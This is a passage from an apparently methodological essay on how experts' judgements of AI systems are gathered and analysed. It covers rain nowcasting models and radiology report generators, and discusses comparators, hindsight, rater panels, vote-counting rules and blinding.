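The shares in the bottom row probably fall because each new model faced stronger competitors, not because rain models were getting worse. In its own study, NowcastNet came first in 67% of the judgements made with hindsight on Chinese storms. In the Nowcast3D study no rival got more than 27%, so NowcastNet's share was at most 27%, although the model had not got worse. The storms, the forecasters and the length of the forecasts also changed from study to study, so the published shares are not enough to separate these effects.

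Ranking systems by their share of first choices can reverse the order of two systems when a near-copy of one is added. Suppose 60 of 100 forecasters prefer model A to model B. If the researchers add A2, a trivially changed copy of A, and A's supporters split evenly between A and A2, those two get 30 first choices each and B gets 40. B then comes first, although most of the panel still prefers A to B. Researchers can avoid this by using the full rankings to report how often each system beat each of the others.

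Even without the full rankings, a reader can work out limits on how often one system beat another. A system that comes first in a judgement has beaten every rival in it. Nowcast3D came first in 57% of judgements with hindsight, so it beat its leading rival in at least that share. The rival came first in 27%, so Nowcast3D beat it in at most 73%. That is a respectable lead, but much smaller than DGMR's near-unanimous lead over PySTEPS.

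Who sets up the competing systems also matters. Zhang and colleagues retrained DGMR themselves, using its published design and settings, and showed forecasts up to three hours ahead, twice the range for which DGMR's developers had tested it. They checked that their version matched the original paper's results and gave all the neural networks the same training data. These precautions were sensible, but developers know their own model best and have little reason to spend weeks tuning someone else's. Where possible, the competing system's developers should supply its outputs or at least approve the settings.

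To compare studies, researchers would need a *common comparator*, one system that appears unchanged in all of them. PySTEPS comes close, since all three studies included it. If each had published how often its new model beat PySTEPS, readers could have compared those three figures, though cautiously, because PySTEPS loses accuracy quickly after the first hour and is easier to beat on a three-hour forecast than on a 90-minute one. It would be better if every new study included the same 30 archived storms, with the same stored PySTEPS forecasts, alongside any other cases and systems its researchers choose.

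A common comparator eventually becomes too weak to separate good models from very good ones, for example once every new model beats PySTEPS 98% of the time. Researchers can then add a stronger comparator and run both for a study or two to link the old results to the new.

Testing all the systems on the same cases takes much less work with automatic metrics than with experts. *Seeing Inside the Storm* (2026) compared a new model with eleven others, including DGMR, NowcastNet and SimVP, on the same radar records of severe US storms. A comparison like this puts all the models on one scale, but only for what the metrics measure.

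### Whether the experts see what happened

The forecasters in the DGMR study judged with hindsight. Zhang and colleagues collected judgements both with hindsight and without it. In the condition without hindsight, forecasters saw only the radar pictures up to the start of the forecast. In both conditions, they could play the forecasts as videos and pause them at any point.

When experts judge forecasts knowing what the weather did, they are judging what Murphy called quality, the match between the forecast and the weather. But they may also reward luck, because a model that happened to predict a storm's path correctly will look better even if its forecast was no more reasonable than its rival's.

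If the forecaster cannot see what happened over the next three hours, she has to judge which forecast is more believable from the recent radar and what she knows about storms. This is closer to a real shift, although working forecasters can also consult satellite pictures and other models. It measures whether forecasters would trust the model, which affects whether they would use it. However, a forecast that is convincing but wrong will score well, and the researchers cannot detect this from these judgements alone.

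NowcastNet was the most popular model under both conditions. These are its first-choice shares, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Storms | With hindsight | Without hindsight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 75.8% (72.1 to 79.3) | 71.9% (66.6 to 76.8) | 3.9 points |
| China | 67.2% (63.1 to 71.1) | 64.4% (58.9 to 69.7) | 2.8 points |

Whether the gaps are larger than chance would produce depends on the number of judgements. The paper does not give this number for each condition, and its supplement has no section on the forecasters' evaluation. Intervals narrow as the number of judgements grows, so their widths can be used to estimate it. They suggest about 560 judgements per country with hindsight and 310 without. That is about 14 per forecaster per country, which roughly fits the 15 cases Zhang and colleagues mention, if they meant 15 per country.

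With these numbers, the margin of error is about 6 points for the US gap and 7 points for the Chinese one. The average of the two gaps is 3.4 points, with a margin of about 4.5, so all of these differences could be due to chance. The calculation treats every judgement as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if the forecasters all ranked the same few storms.

The difference between the two countries is bigger, at 8.6 points with hindsight, and harder to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese forecasters may have judged US storms with some bias, but expect it to be minor. Another possible reason is that the models had trained on much more US data. Changing the set of storms affected NowcastNet's share more than hiding the outcome did.

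Chen and colleagues asked 160 forecasters to rank forecasts for 23 cases each, 13 with hindsight and 10 without. The forecasters ranked Nowcast3D first in 57% of judgements with hindsight and 51% without. If all 2,080 judgements with hindsight and 1,600 without were independent, the margin of error on the 6-point gap would be only about 3 points, so the gap would be clearly larger than chance would explain.

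But all 160 forecasters ranked the same 13 storms with hindsight and a different 10 storms without it, so the 13 storms may have suited Nowcast3D better. DGMR's shares on its three hand-picked storms were 93%, 73% and 73%, a standard deviation of about 12 points. If Nowcast3D's share varies as much from storm to storm, the averages for the two sets of storms would typically differ by about 12 × √(1/13 + 1/10), or 5 points, even if seeing the outcome made no difference. The choice of storms could then easily explain a gap of 6 points. Using more storms would have reduced this uncertainty, but adding forecasters would not.

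A fairer test would use the same storms under both conditions. For each storm, the researchers would show the outcome to only a random half of the panel, then compare the two halves. Differences between storms would then no longer distort the gap.

Suppose a forecaster ranks two models' forecasts for 100 storms without hindsight, then ranks the same forecasts months later with the observed rain beside them. Even if the forecaster's overall preference between the models were the same both times, that would not show that forecasters can tell in advance which forecast will turn out better.

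| | New model first with hindsight | Rival first with hindsight | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model first without hindsight | 35 | 22 | 57 |
| Rival first without hindsight | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The forecaster gave the same verdict both times on only 53 storms, even though the new model's totals, 57 and 60, are close. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with these totals would agree on about 51, so her first impressions told her almost nothing about which forecast would look better once the rain had fallen. On 22 nights she would have trusted the new model and later wished she had used the other. The published shares for NowcastNet and Nowcast3D are totals, so they don't rule out a pattern like this. Researchers who collect both kinds of judgement on the same cases should publish the whole table. The difference between the two judgements also matters for overseeing AI systems,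 since people often have to approve an output before anyone can know whether it was right.

### Judging forecasts live

Instead of using archived storms, a study can have experts judge forecasts of weather that has not happened yet. The best-known example is the Spring Forecasting Experiment in Norman, Oklahoma. Two bodies within the US weather agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), lead it: the Storm Prediction Center, which forecasts severe storms nationwide, and the National Severe Storms Laboratory. According to NOAA's *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2023*, it has run every year since 2000, at the height of the severe-weather season. NOAA's *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2024* gives that year's dates as 29 April to 31 May.

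In 2025 the participants judged the skill and usefulness of five AI *emulators* in forecasting severe weather about seven days ahead. Emulators are networks that learn to do the work of traditional physics-based weather models with a fraction of the computing power. NOAA (2025) explained that emulators had already beaten traditional models on measures of skill but had been tested little in the conditions in which forecasters work. The organisers also wanted to know how much an emulator's forecast depends on the weather data it starts from. If two emulators start from different data, forecasters may prefer one because of its data rather than its design. In WeatherNation's *NOAA Annual Spring Hazardous Weather Testbed Underway*, Clark, one of the scientists involved, says the team controls as many variables as possible so that it can explain why systems perform differently.

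In a live evaluation, nobody can choose storms that favour a particular model, and no model can have trained on the test weather. But researchers have to take whatever weather comes. Five weeks contain about 25 working days, and a single large weather system can account for several of them. A quiet May could bring few severe storms, and a good result in an Oklahoma spring is weak evidence about winter floods in Britain. Researchers also cannot rerun the season for a model finished in June. They can archive the season's forecasts and storms, but the storms will no longer be new, and later models may train on them.

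Comparators are a problem in live evaluation too. OpenSnow, a weather company, reports in *StormNet ranks first outperforming Google and other models* that its storm model came first in the 2026 experiment overall, in every week and for every lead time. If so, the weekly results make it less likely that one lucky storm decided the ranking. The Google model in the title is WeatherNext 2, a general weather emulator from Google DeepMind whose output needed a further step to become probabilities of severe storms. The participants were therefore rating the emulator and that step together. To find out which was responsible for the lower ranking, the organisers would have to put several emulators through the same step, or one emulator through several different steps.

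## Choosing the experts and the question they answer

After choosing the cases and the systems to compare, the researcher has to decide which experts to ask and what to ask them. Either choice can change which system wins. Radiology reports are a good example because a radiologist writes them, but an oncologist or emergency doctor uses them to treat the patient.

### Writers and readers of the same report

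Most CT reports end with an *impression*, a few lines that sum up the findings for the doctor who ordered the scan. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared three sources of impressions for 200 CT scans of cancer patients at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. The first was the radiologist who wrote the original report. The second was a custom model from the company Rad AI, trained on two to five years of past reports by the same radiologists. The third was OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4.1, which received detailed instructions but no sample reports. Both models worked from the radiologist's written findings, so the study tested their ability to summarise findings rather than read scans.

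Rad AI sells the custom model, and the paper's authors all work for Rad AI or the cancer centre. Rad AI therefore helped design a test of its own product, and the same team wrote the instructions for the rival model.

Ten doctors judged the impressions without knowing their sources and picked a favourite for each case. The four radiologists who had written the originals each judged 50 of their own cases, at least six months after the most recent scan. Three independent radiologists and three oncologists judged 80 cases each, so each group covered all 200 cases, with 40 judged by two people. The shares below are calculated from the published differences between shares, since each row's three shares must add up to 100%.

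| Raters | Preferred the original | Preferred the custom model | Preferred GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Independent radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

The original radiologists slightly favoured their own text, choosing it 105 times and the custom model's 87 times. The published test gives this lead a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold for significance, but it treats the two shares as if they came from separate sets of cases. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

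Authors find it hard to judge their own work impartially. They may recognise their phrasing even after six months, and they know what they meant by it. In this study they were also comparing their own text with that of a model trained to imitate it. The independent radiologists had no attachment to either text and split almost evenly between the two, which is better evidence that the custom model's summaries are about as good as a radiologist's. The authors' answers are more useful for predicting whether they would accept the model's drafts at work.

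Both groups of radiologists rejected GPT-4.1, although they rated its impressions slightly more complete than the others and about as correct. They disliked the length. GPT-4.1 wrote 75 words on average, compared with 41 for the radiologists and 34 for the custom model. Both groups gave it less than 1.4 on a three-point scale for conciseness. The oncologists chose it about as often as the other two and found it slightly clearer, though no more useful. A hospital that consulted only its radiologists would have ruled out GPT-4.1, even though the oncologists' answers gave little reason to pay for a custom model.

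Three oncologists at one cancer centre can't represent all oncologists. The groups also answered different questions. Only the radiologists rated conciseness, and only the oncologists rated clarity and clinical usefulness, so we can't tell whether the oncologists failed to notice the extra length or noticed it and didn't mind. Asking every group a few of the same questions would have settled this.

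### When experts disagree with one another

Phadke and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement on the cases that had two raters, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement ranged from −0.09, for oncologists rating clinical usefulness, to 0.67, for independent radiologists rating conciseness. For correctness, it was only 0.03, perhaps partly because the radiologists gave nearly every impression top marks, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance.

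The agreement figures also help to explain the table. Independent radiologists agreed barely more than chance (0.03) on which impression they preferred, so one radiologist's choice between the original and the custom model is almost no help in predicting a colleague's. The oncologists agreed more (0.29), even though as a group they had no favourite source. They may have had real preferences that varied by case, such as a long impression for one patient and a short one for another. With only 40 cases, however, the oncologists' true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5.

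Phadke and colleagues interpret the disagreement as legitimate differences in judgement and taste. That is reasonable for the amount of detail, which half of the written comments mentioned, but harder to accept for correctness, because if one radiologist thinks a summary is correct and another thinks it is wrong, at least one is mistaken. The team gave raters no training, to avoid steering them. A compromise would be to use a few practice cases to teach raters what each criterion means, without guiding their choice of a favourite.

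### Trainees, specialists and local habits

Trainees are usually easier to recruit than specialists, but they may judge errors differently. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested MAIRA-X, a report-writing model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, with six senior radiologists and three residents (doctors still training in radiology). Residents and seniors accepted about the same share of reports without changes. But residents more often judged that a report contained a critical error, and seniors saw a larger disadvantage for the AI reports compared with the originals.

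Other studies found less difference between specialists and trainees. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, one specialist and two residents all rated radiologists' reports on spine scans above AI-written ones. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to tell human-written ultrasound reports from AI ones. From the text alone, specialists were right 56% of the time and trainees 68%. When they also saw the images, specialists did slightly better than trainees. None of these differences was statistically significant. Since the effect of seniority is hard to predict, researchers who mix the two groups should report each group's answers separately. Trainees belong on the panel if they will use the system, but researchers making a claim about accuracy need people who are likely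 to notice what the AI has missed.

Experts' ratings also reflect the habits of the place where they work. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, a Korean study, notes that radiologists in Korea usually write concise reports. One of its raters consistently gave low clarity scores to reports by MedGemma, a Google model that tends to list findings one by one. The same reports might have scored well in a hospital where long lists are normal.

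Researchers sometimes ask experts to judge on someone else's behalf. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, 20 physicians gave 200 evaluations of radiologists' reports and simplified AI versions. They preferred the radiologist's report in 74% of evaluations but judged the AI version better suited to patients in 81%. A doctor can want the precise version for herself and the plain one for her patient, so reporting only one answer would misrepresent the physicians' views. Their judgment about what suits patients is also only a guess, and researchers can ask patients directly, as this study did.

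### Choosing, ranking and rating

The simplest format is a forced choice, in which the rater must pick the better of two reports. It is quick and produces a simple percentage, but a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and that guess counts as much as a strong preference. A 50% share could mean that the two reports are equally good in every case, or that each is much better in half of the cases.

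Ranking collects more comparisons from each case. For *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023), radiologists ranked several versions of the findings for each of 246 chest X-rays, with one radiologist per case. In *ClinFusion* (2026), six radiologists ranked four AI reports on each of 300 scans separately for factual accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. Separate rankings can show that one report is the most accurate while another is the most complete. They don't show how much better one report is than another, or whether the best one is safe to use.

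Allowing ties spares raters from guessing, but "equivalent" can mean that both reports are excellent, that both are poor, or that the rater couldn't tell. Analysts can also count ties in favour of either side, as in the earlier example of 100 chest X-rays.

A rating scale can show that both reports are bad, but the result depends on where researchers set the cutoff between good and bad. In the 2025 preprint of the Korean study, raters said whether each report was acceptable as it stood or after minor revision. These are the shares of reports rated acceptable in one subgroup of cases.

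| Source of report | Acceptable as is or with minor revision | Acceptable as is |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 71.7% | 38.1% |
| AIRead | 85.0% | 57.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 64.7% | 37.5% |
| MedVersa | 61.4% | 37.5% |

MedVersa did significantly worse than the radiologists by the lenient standard but matched them by the strict one. Only AIRead did better than the radiologists by both. The acceptability ratings also failed to reflect a serious fault in MAIRA-2, an earlier relative of MAIRA-X. It matched the radiologists by the strict standard, although raters identified invented findings in 19.2% of its reports and in none of theirs.

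The wording of the rating scale also affects the results. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues reported in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (October 2026) that MedGemma's chest X-ray reports were at least as good as the originals for 68% of normal X-rays and 49% of abnormal ones. They also found that 81% of the model's reports would probably lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals or better ones. The 81% includes reports that were worse than the original, but not in a way that would change the patient's care. Overall, between 49% and 68% of the reports were at least as good as the originals, so these worse reports make up between 13% and 32% of the total. Both results are useful, but someone who read only the 81% might overestimate the quality of MedGemma's reports.

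These figures come from a single radiologist, who judged 306 cases. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which published the same results a year earlier, the radiologist knew which report was the AI's. Sellergren and colleagues compare the 81% with 73% for Med-Gemini, an older and larger Google model. But in the Med-Gemini study, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), the researchers hid the sources and shuffled the reports. Both studies used the same set of X-rays, but this difference in method could account for some or all of the 8-percentage-point gap.

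### Marking errors

Researchers can also ask experts to find the errors in each report. Sharma and colleagues used 600 chest X-ray studies, half chosen to resemble the hospital's expected mix and half to include more tubes and catheters. Each study had an original report and one by MAIRA-X. Two senior radiologists and a resident checked every report without knowing its source. They corrected wrong sentences and added missing ones, but were told not to change the style. They also graded each error as critical or minor. An error was critical if it might endanger the patient or misdirect care.

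Reviewers found critical errors in 3.0% of original reports and 4.6% of AI reports. The paper's abstract calls these rates "comparable", but the AI's rate is about one and a half times as high, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0057). The size of the gap also depends on whether sentences or reports are counted. 97.7% of original sentences and 97.4% of AI sentences were free of errors, but 84.5% of original reports needed no changes, compared with 79.4% of AI reports. A report with one bad sentence counts as needing changes, while its correct sentences still raise the per-sentence score.

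Marking errors gives an absolute result, which a preference cannot, but the result depends on what reviewers notice. In the study, 82% of sentence errors and omissions were marked by only one of the three reviewers. The three most senior radiologists therefore rechecked every case with a supposed critical error and decided by majority. The critical error rates fell to 1.2% for the original reports and 3.1% for the AI reports. The gap grew only slightly in percentage points, but the AI's rate was now about two and a half times the radiologists'. This second review could only remove critical errors, because it excluded reports in which nobody had marked one.

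Reviewers may also flag statements that they cannot check. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) tested Flamingo-CXR, a Google model for writing chest X-ray reports. The reviewers saw a single frontal image, whereas the people who wrote the original reports also had the patient's history and earlier scans. If an original report described a change since an earlier X-ray, a reviewer could mark that as an incorrect finding.

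An error count also doesn't measure how pleasant or easy to use a report is. Tanno and colleagues asked radiologists to compare AI reports with versions that other radiologists had corrected. For the US cases, at least one radiologist found the corrected report as good as the original or better in only 66% of comparisons, partly because some corrections made the text clumsy. For example, one replaced a whole sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart).

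*Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the Flamingo-CXR study, shows how different the two kinds of answer can look. For X-rays of inpatients and outpatients, at least half of the panel considered 77.7% of the AI reports preferable or equivalent to the human ones. In the same setting, 24.8% of cases had clinically significant errors in both reports, 22.8% only in the AI report and 14.0% only in the human one. In total, 47.6% of AI reports and 38.8% of human reports contained a significant error. The preference result alone does not show how often the AI reports had significant errors, and the AI's error rate needs to be compared with the radiologists', which was also high.

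### Turning a panel's votes into a headline

The published Flamingo-CXR figure for intensive care patients was 56.1%. Like the 77.7%, it is the share of AI reports that "half or more of the panel" judged either better than the human report or equivalent to it. This definition is generous to the AI because it counts both ties between the reports and evenly divided panels in the AI's favour.

Suppose two radiologists independently compare AI reports with human ones, and each prefers the human report in 55% of cases and rates the AI report as better or equivalent in the other 45%. Both prefer the human report in 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of cases. In the other 70%, at least one radiologist, or half the panel, rates the AI report as better or equivalent. The AI report can therefore be "preferred or equivalent by half or more of the panel" in 70% of cases, although each radiologist prefers the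 human report in 55%. By the same rule, half or more of the panel prefers the human report in 80% of cases. The two results add up to more than 100% because cases where the radiologists disagree count towards both.

The size of the panel matters as much as the rule. With the same 45% from each rater, the results would be as follows.

| Who must accept the AI report | Reports that pass |
|---|---|
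| Both of two raters | 20% |
| At least one of two | 70% |
| At least two of three | 43% |
| At least two of four | 61% |
| At least three of five | 41% |

"Half or more" describes every row except the first. It requires a majority when the number of raters is odd, but a tied vote is enough when the number is even.

Real raters are not fully independent, because they find some reports good or bad for the same reasons. The effect is visible in the 2023 preprint, where two radiologists from a pool of 16 in India judged each case. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* reports that, for abnormal X-rays from the US, individual radiologists accepted the AI report 42% of the time. Both radiologists preferred the human report in 38% of cases, so at least one accepted the AI report in the other 62%, compared with the 66% expected if raters were independent. So both accepted it in 22%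 of cases and only one did in 40%. The same votes could therefore be reported as 22%, 42% or 62% acceptance, depending on whether the study counts cases that both radiologists accepted, individual votes, or cases that at least one accepted.

If the published study also used two radiologists per case, "half or more of the panel" means "at least one of two", but it may have used more. The preprint reported that at least one of two radiologists accepted the AI report in more than 60% of the US cases. The published figure for intensive care is lower, at 56.1%, so the two figures cannot come from the same votes counted in the same way. Panel size matters because, if raters judged independently, each would have to accept about 34% of reports to produce 56.1% with panels of two, 54% with three, and 42% with four.

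Other studies use stricter rules. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) counted a report as preferred when three or more experts chose it. By that rule, the AI's reports were preferred to those of junior radiologists in 30% of cases, and reports that junior radiologists wrote with the AI's help were preferred to those written without it in 52.7%. This rule is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the panel, because three votes are unanimous on a panel of three but a bare majority on a panel of five.

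Researchers who need a single verdict per report can save work by calling in a third rater only when the first two disagree, as Jeong and colleagues did when they checked their rewritten reports. This gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of three raters if the third judges independently. With two possible answers and the 45% from the example, it takes about 2.5 readings per report instead of 3.

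A preference study rarely needs a single verdict. It is clearer to publish the shares of individual judgements that favoured the AI, the human and neither, along with the number of raters per case and how often they agreed. Readers can then see whether the panel was divided and apply their own rule for reaching a verdict.

### A question to start from

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its radiologists should work from an AI system's drafts, and it runs a study that compares a draft from the AI with one from a junior radiologist. It could use the following wording.

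> You will see a chest X-ray, the patient's history and earlier X-rays, and two draft reports, A and B. In each draft, correct any statement you believe is wrong and add any finding you believe is missing. Mark a correction as critical if the mistake could change this patient's treatment. Don't change wording that is only a matter of taste. If you had to sign one of these reports today, which draft would you rather have started from: A, B or no preference?

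| Phrase | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "history and earlier X-rays" | Raters need what the author of each draft had, or they may mark a true comparison with an old scan as an error. |
| "correct any statement you believe is wrong" | Preferences alone cannot show that both drafts are bad. Making corrections first also ensures that raters read both drafts closely before they choose. |
| "add any finding you believe is missing" | Omissions are easy to overlook in a fluent report. In the MAIRA-X study, 12.7% of AI reports and 8.0% of the originals had at least one. |
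| "could change this patient's treatment" | Radiologists disagree about which errors are serious, and a concrete consequence gives them a common standard. |
| "only a matter of taste" | This keeps a hospital's house style out of the error count, though it can still affect the preference. |
| "had to sign one of these reports today" | Every rater imagines the same task, instead of choosing her own meaning of "better". |
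| "rather have started from" | A draft is useful if it saves work, and this can depend on more than the number of errors. |
| "no preference" | Raters don't have to guess, and researchers can publish ties as a separate share. |

The question above mentions starting from a draft because acceptance rates don't measure the effort of checking and revising one. At a debate reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), one speaker cited a study in which thoracic radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI-written chest X-ray reports without changes, but she pointed out that reviewing and revising a draft can take as much effort as writing a report from scratch. The question compares two drafts, so it cannot show whether either is better than starting without one. To find out, the hospital would have to time its radiologists with and without a draft.

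Oncologists don't sign radiology reports, so the question for them would need a different ending. They could read both reports in the form they normally receive and say which they would rather use to plan the patient's treatment. They should not have to correct the radiology, but they could underline anything they found unclear or would want to phone the radiologist about.

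## Keeping the comparison blind and detecting bias

In the hospital's question, a radiologist chooses between drafts labelled A and B. The labels are meant to stop her from favouring a colleague over a machine, or the reverse, but they don't work if she can tell from the text who wrote each draft.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' existing answers to 70 questions about medicines, which hospital staff had sent to an advice service in Hanover, with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, a model since replaced by newer ones. The researchers deleted sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence", shuffled each pair and labelled the answers A and B. Two of the three evaluators still identified the AI's answer in all 70 pairs, and the third did so in 69. The evaluators preferred the physician's answer in 97% to 100% of cases.

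The physicians' answers were probably better than ChatGPT's. Two other investigators looked for serious errors and found that ChatGPT had described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, an error anyone can verify. But the evaluators' near-unanimous preference for the physicians adds little to that evidence, because the evaluators had co-written the paper and knew which answers were the AI's.

### What gives the source away

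Length is the most obvious clue to whether a person or an AI wrote an answer. In the Hanover study, ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had 77. The gap was much wider in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, the Korean study of emergency-department X-rays, where MedGemma's reports had a median of 275 words and the radiologists' had 5. Bullet points, headings and disclaimers are also clues.

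Typical errors can also reveal the source. The AI models in the Korean study were given a single X-ray per patient, but some of their reports mentioned changes since an earlier one. The researchers had left out patients whose original report made such a comparison, so a rater who saw a comparison could be sure that an AI had written the report. Raters also often found invented information in MAIRA-2's reports, but almost never in the radiologists'.

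Other clues are harder to spot, such as which earlier results a proof relies on. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and list everything each proof relied on. They compared these lists with the citations in Thomas Heath's English translation, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Three separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.68 with one another but about 0.37 with Heath. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, the starting points of Euclid's system, compared with 13% of Heath's. All three models' proofs were also longer than Heath's on average.

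This is good evidence that AI proofs can have a recognisable style, but part of the difference comes from citation practice. The models had to list every item they used, while Heath often leaves obvious steps uncited. In about two thirds of the propositions, Opus followed the same logical path as Heath and differed only in how detailed its citations were. The study also had only one human text, so it couldn't measure how much two mathematicians would differ. Li and colleagues didn't test whether mathematicians can recognise the style, though one who knew about the citations could probably learn to.

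### Disguising the source

The Hanover team did not restrict ChatGPT's style, but Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, made their chatbot imitate the human experts. They took readers' letters about mental health from a Swedish newspaper, along with the answers its experts had published. A chatbot based on GPT-4 answered the same letters, with 20 earlier columns to draw on and instructions to write like a psychologist with a newspaper column. The researchers then removed bullet points and other signs of AI writing. The 43 clinicians who judged the answers identified the source correctly 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models, tasks and raters differed from those in Hanover, so the disguise may not be the only reason the clinicians could not tell the sources apart.

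It also changed what the study measured, because the clinicians judged a chatbot that researchers had coached and edited, which is different from what an ordinary user would get. Every way of hiding the source has a similar drawback.

| Remedy | What it hides | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put both texts into one template | Layout and order of topics | A well-organised text loses its advantage, and an empty heading draws attention to an omission |
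| Rewrite both texts in one style | Phrasing and tone | The rewriter may clear up a confusing sentence or add a mistake |
| Match the lengths | Number of words | Cutting may remove correct findings, and padding makes a text worse |
| Tell the AI to imitate the human style | Some of all three | The result applies only to the system with those instructions, which may not work |

The last remedy failed with Euclid. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions over starting points, its citations hardly changed.

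Researchers should edit the AI's text and the human's in the same way, because polishing only the AI's would give it an unfair advantage. They should also leave factual errors in place, even if these reveal the source. For example, deleting an invented comparison with an earlier X-ray would help keep the study blind, but it would also hide an error that the experts should be judging.

Rewriting is safest when the study is about content. When Jeong and colleagues had an AI model reword radiology reports, the reports almost always kept their clinical meaning. But rewriting would defeat the purpose of a study about clarity, because it makes both texts about equally clear. A reasonable compromise is to rewrite the texts in a random third of cases and show the originals in the rest. If the preference is about the same in both groups, style was probably not the reason for it.

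### Testing the blinding

The simplest test is to ask raters which text the AI wrote and compare their answers with chance. In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for an AI system that writes case reports, the journal articles in which doctors describe a rare or unusual patient. Each of 32 clinicians read five pairs of reports, and each pair contained one report by the AI and one already published, in random order. The clinicians guessed which report was the AI's and chose the better one, picking the AI's more often. Twenty-six of them correctly identified the AI's report in at most three pairs, and the team concluded that most "did not consistently distinguish" the two sources.

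A clinician who tosses a coin for every pair would usually meet that standard. Five guesses have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely outcomes. All five guesses are right in one outcome, and exactly four are right in five. The other 26 have three or fewer right, so the probability of meeting the standard is 26/32, or 81.25%, which Chu and colleagues also report. The study had 32 clinicians, so 26 is the number expected to meet the standard if all of them were guessing.

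That fits well with successful blinding, but the standard is so easy to meet that it rules out few other explanations. The table shows how often clinicians with different levels of skill would meet it.

| Share of pairs a clinician gets right in the long run | Chance of three or fewer right out of five | Expected number out of 32 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 26 |
| 60% | 66% | 21 |
| 70% | 47% | 15 |
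| 80% | 26% | 8 |

A clinician who can spot the AI's report four times out of five still has a one in four chance of being counted as unable to do so consistently. The paper counts 26 clinicians as unable, but does not give the total number of correct guesses. If those 26 each got three of their five guesses right and the other six got all five, the total would be 108 out of 160, or 67.5%, which is far above chance. If the 26 got none right and the other six got four each, the total would be 24, or 15%, and the clinicians would have been able to tell the reports apart but wrong about which was which. A group of four AI judges doing the same task picked out the AI's report 63.9% of the time, which gives some reason to suspect that the reports contained clues.

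A stricter test would use all 160 guesses. Pure guessing gives 80 correct on average, with a standard deviation of √(160 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 6.3. A total of 93 or more, or 67 or fewer, would be good evidence that the clinicians could tell the reports apart. A total closer to 80 would not show that they couldn't, just as finding no difference does not prove parity. The researchers should decide beforehand how much recognition they can accept, for example a true accuracy between 40% and 60%, and require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within that range. With 160 guesses, the interval extends about 7.7 percentage points on either side of the observed accuracy, so the total would have to be between 77 and 83.

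Clinicians who were just guessing would pass this test, by scoring between 77 and 83, only about four times in ten. Most other results would be inconclusive. With about 260 guesses, they would pass about 80% of the time. Both calculations assume that the guesses are independent, so researchers need more of them if some clinicians are better at guessing than others.

When raters see one text at a time, an overall accuracy of 50% can be misleading, because someone who calls every text human will be right about half of an evenly mixed set. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists classified 49.3% of research abstracts correctly, but recognised human abstracts more often than AI ones. Ear, nose and throat doctors in a similar study were right 44.7% of the time and more often mistook human abstracts for AI. Researchers should report accuracy separately for each source, or show the texts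 in pairs.

Raters should guess which draft the AI wrote only after they have given their preference, so that the question doesn't make them suspicious while they are judging. But a rater who has just rejected a draft may attribute it to the AI for that reason alone. To find out whether the drafts contain clues to their source, the researchers can ask a second group of experts to guess without giving a preference.

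### When raters suspect that a text is AI-made

Judges' beliefs about who wrote an answer may affect their ratings even when those beliefs are wrong. The Swedish clinicians guessed the source no better than chance, but they gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. Those answers averaged 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality, compared with 2.93 for answers they believed were the AI's. For emotional empathy, the averages were 4.12 and 2.42. The AI's answers actually scored slightly higher than the experts' on both measures.

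Franke Föyen and colleagues call this a bias towards experts, and it may be one. But the clinicians formed their beliefs while reading, and some may have decided that an answer was the AI's because it seemed cold or shallow. Their low opinion of the text would then have caused the suspicion, and we cannot tell from these data which came first.

If raters favour text they believe a human wrote, this bias can distort the results even when they are poor at guessing which text that is. Suppose they always choose the text they believe is human. If their guesses are no better than chance, they will choose the AI's text half the time, however good or bad it is, and the researchers will report that the AI is as good as a human. If they guess correctly 70% of the time, the AI will win only 30% of comparisons.

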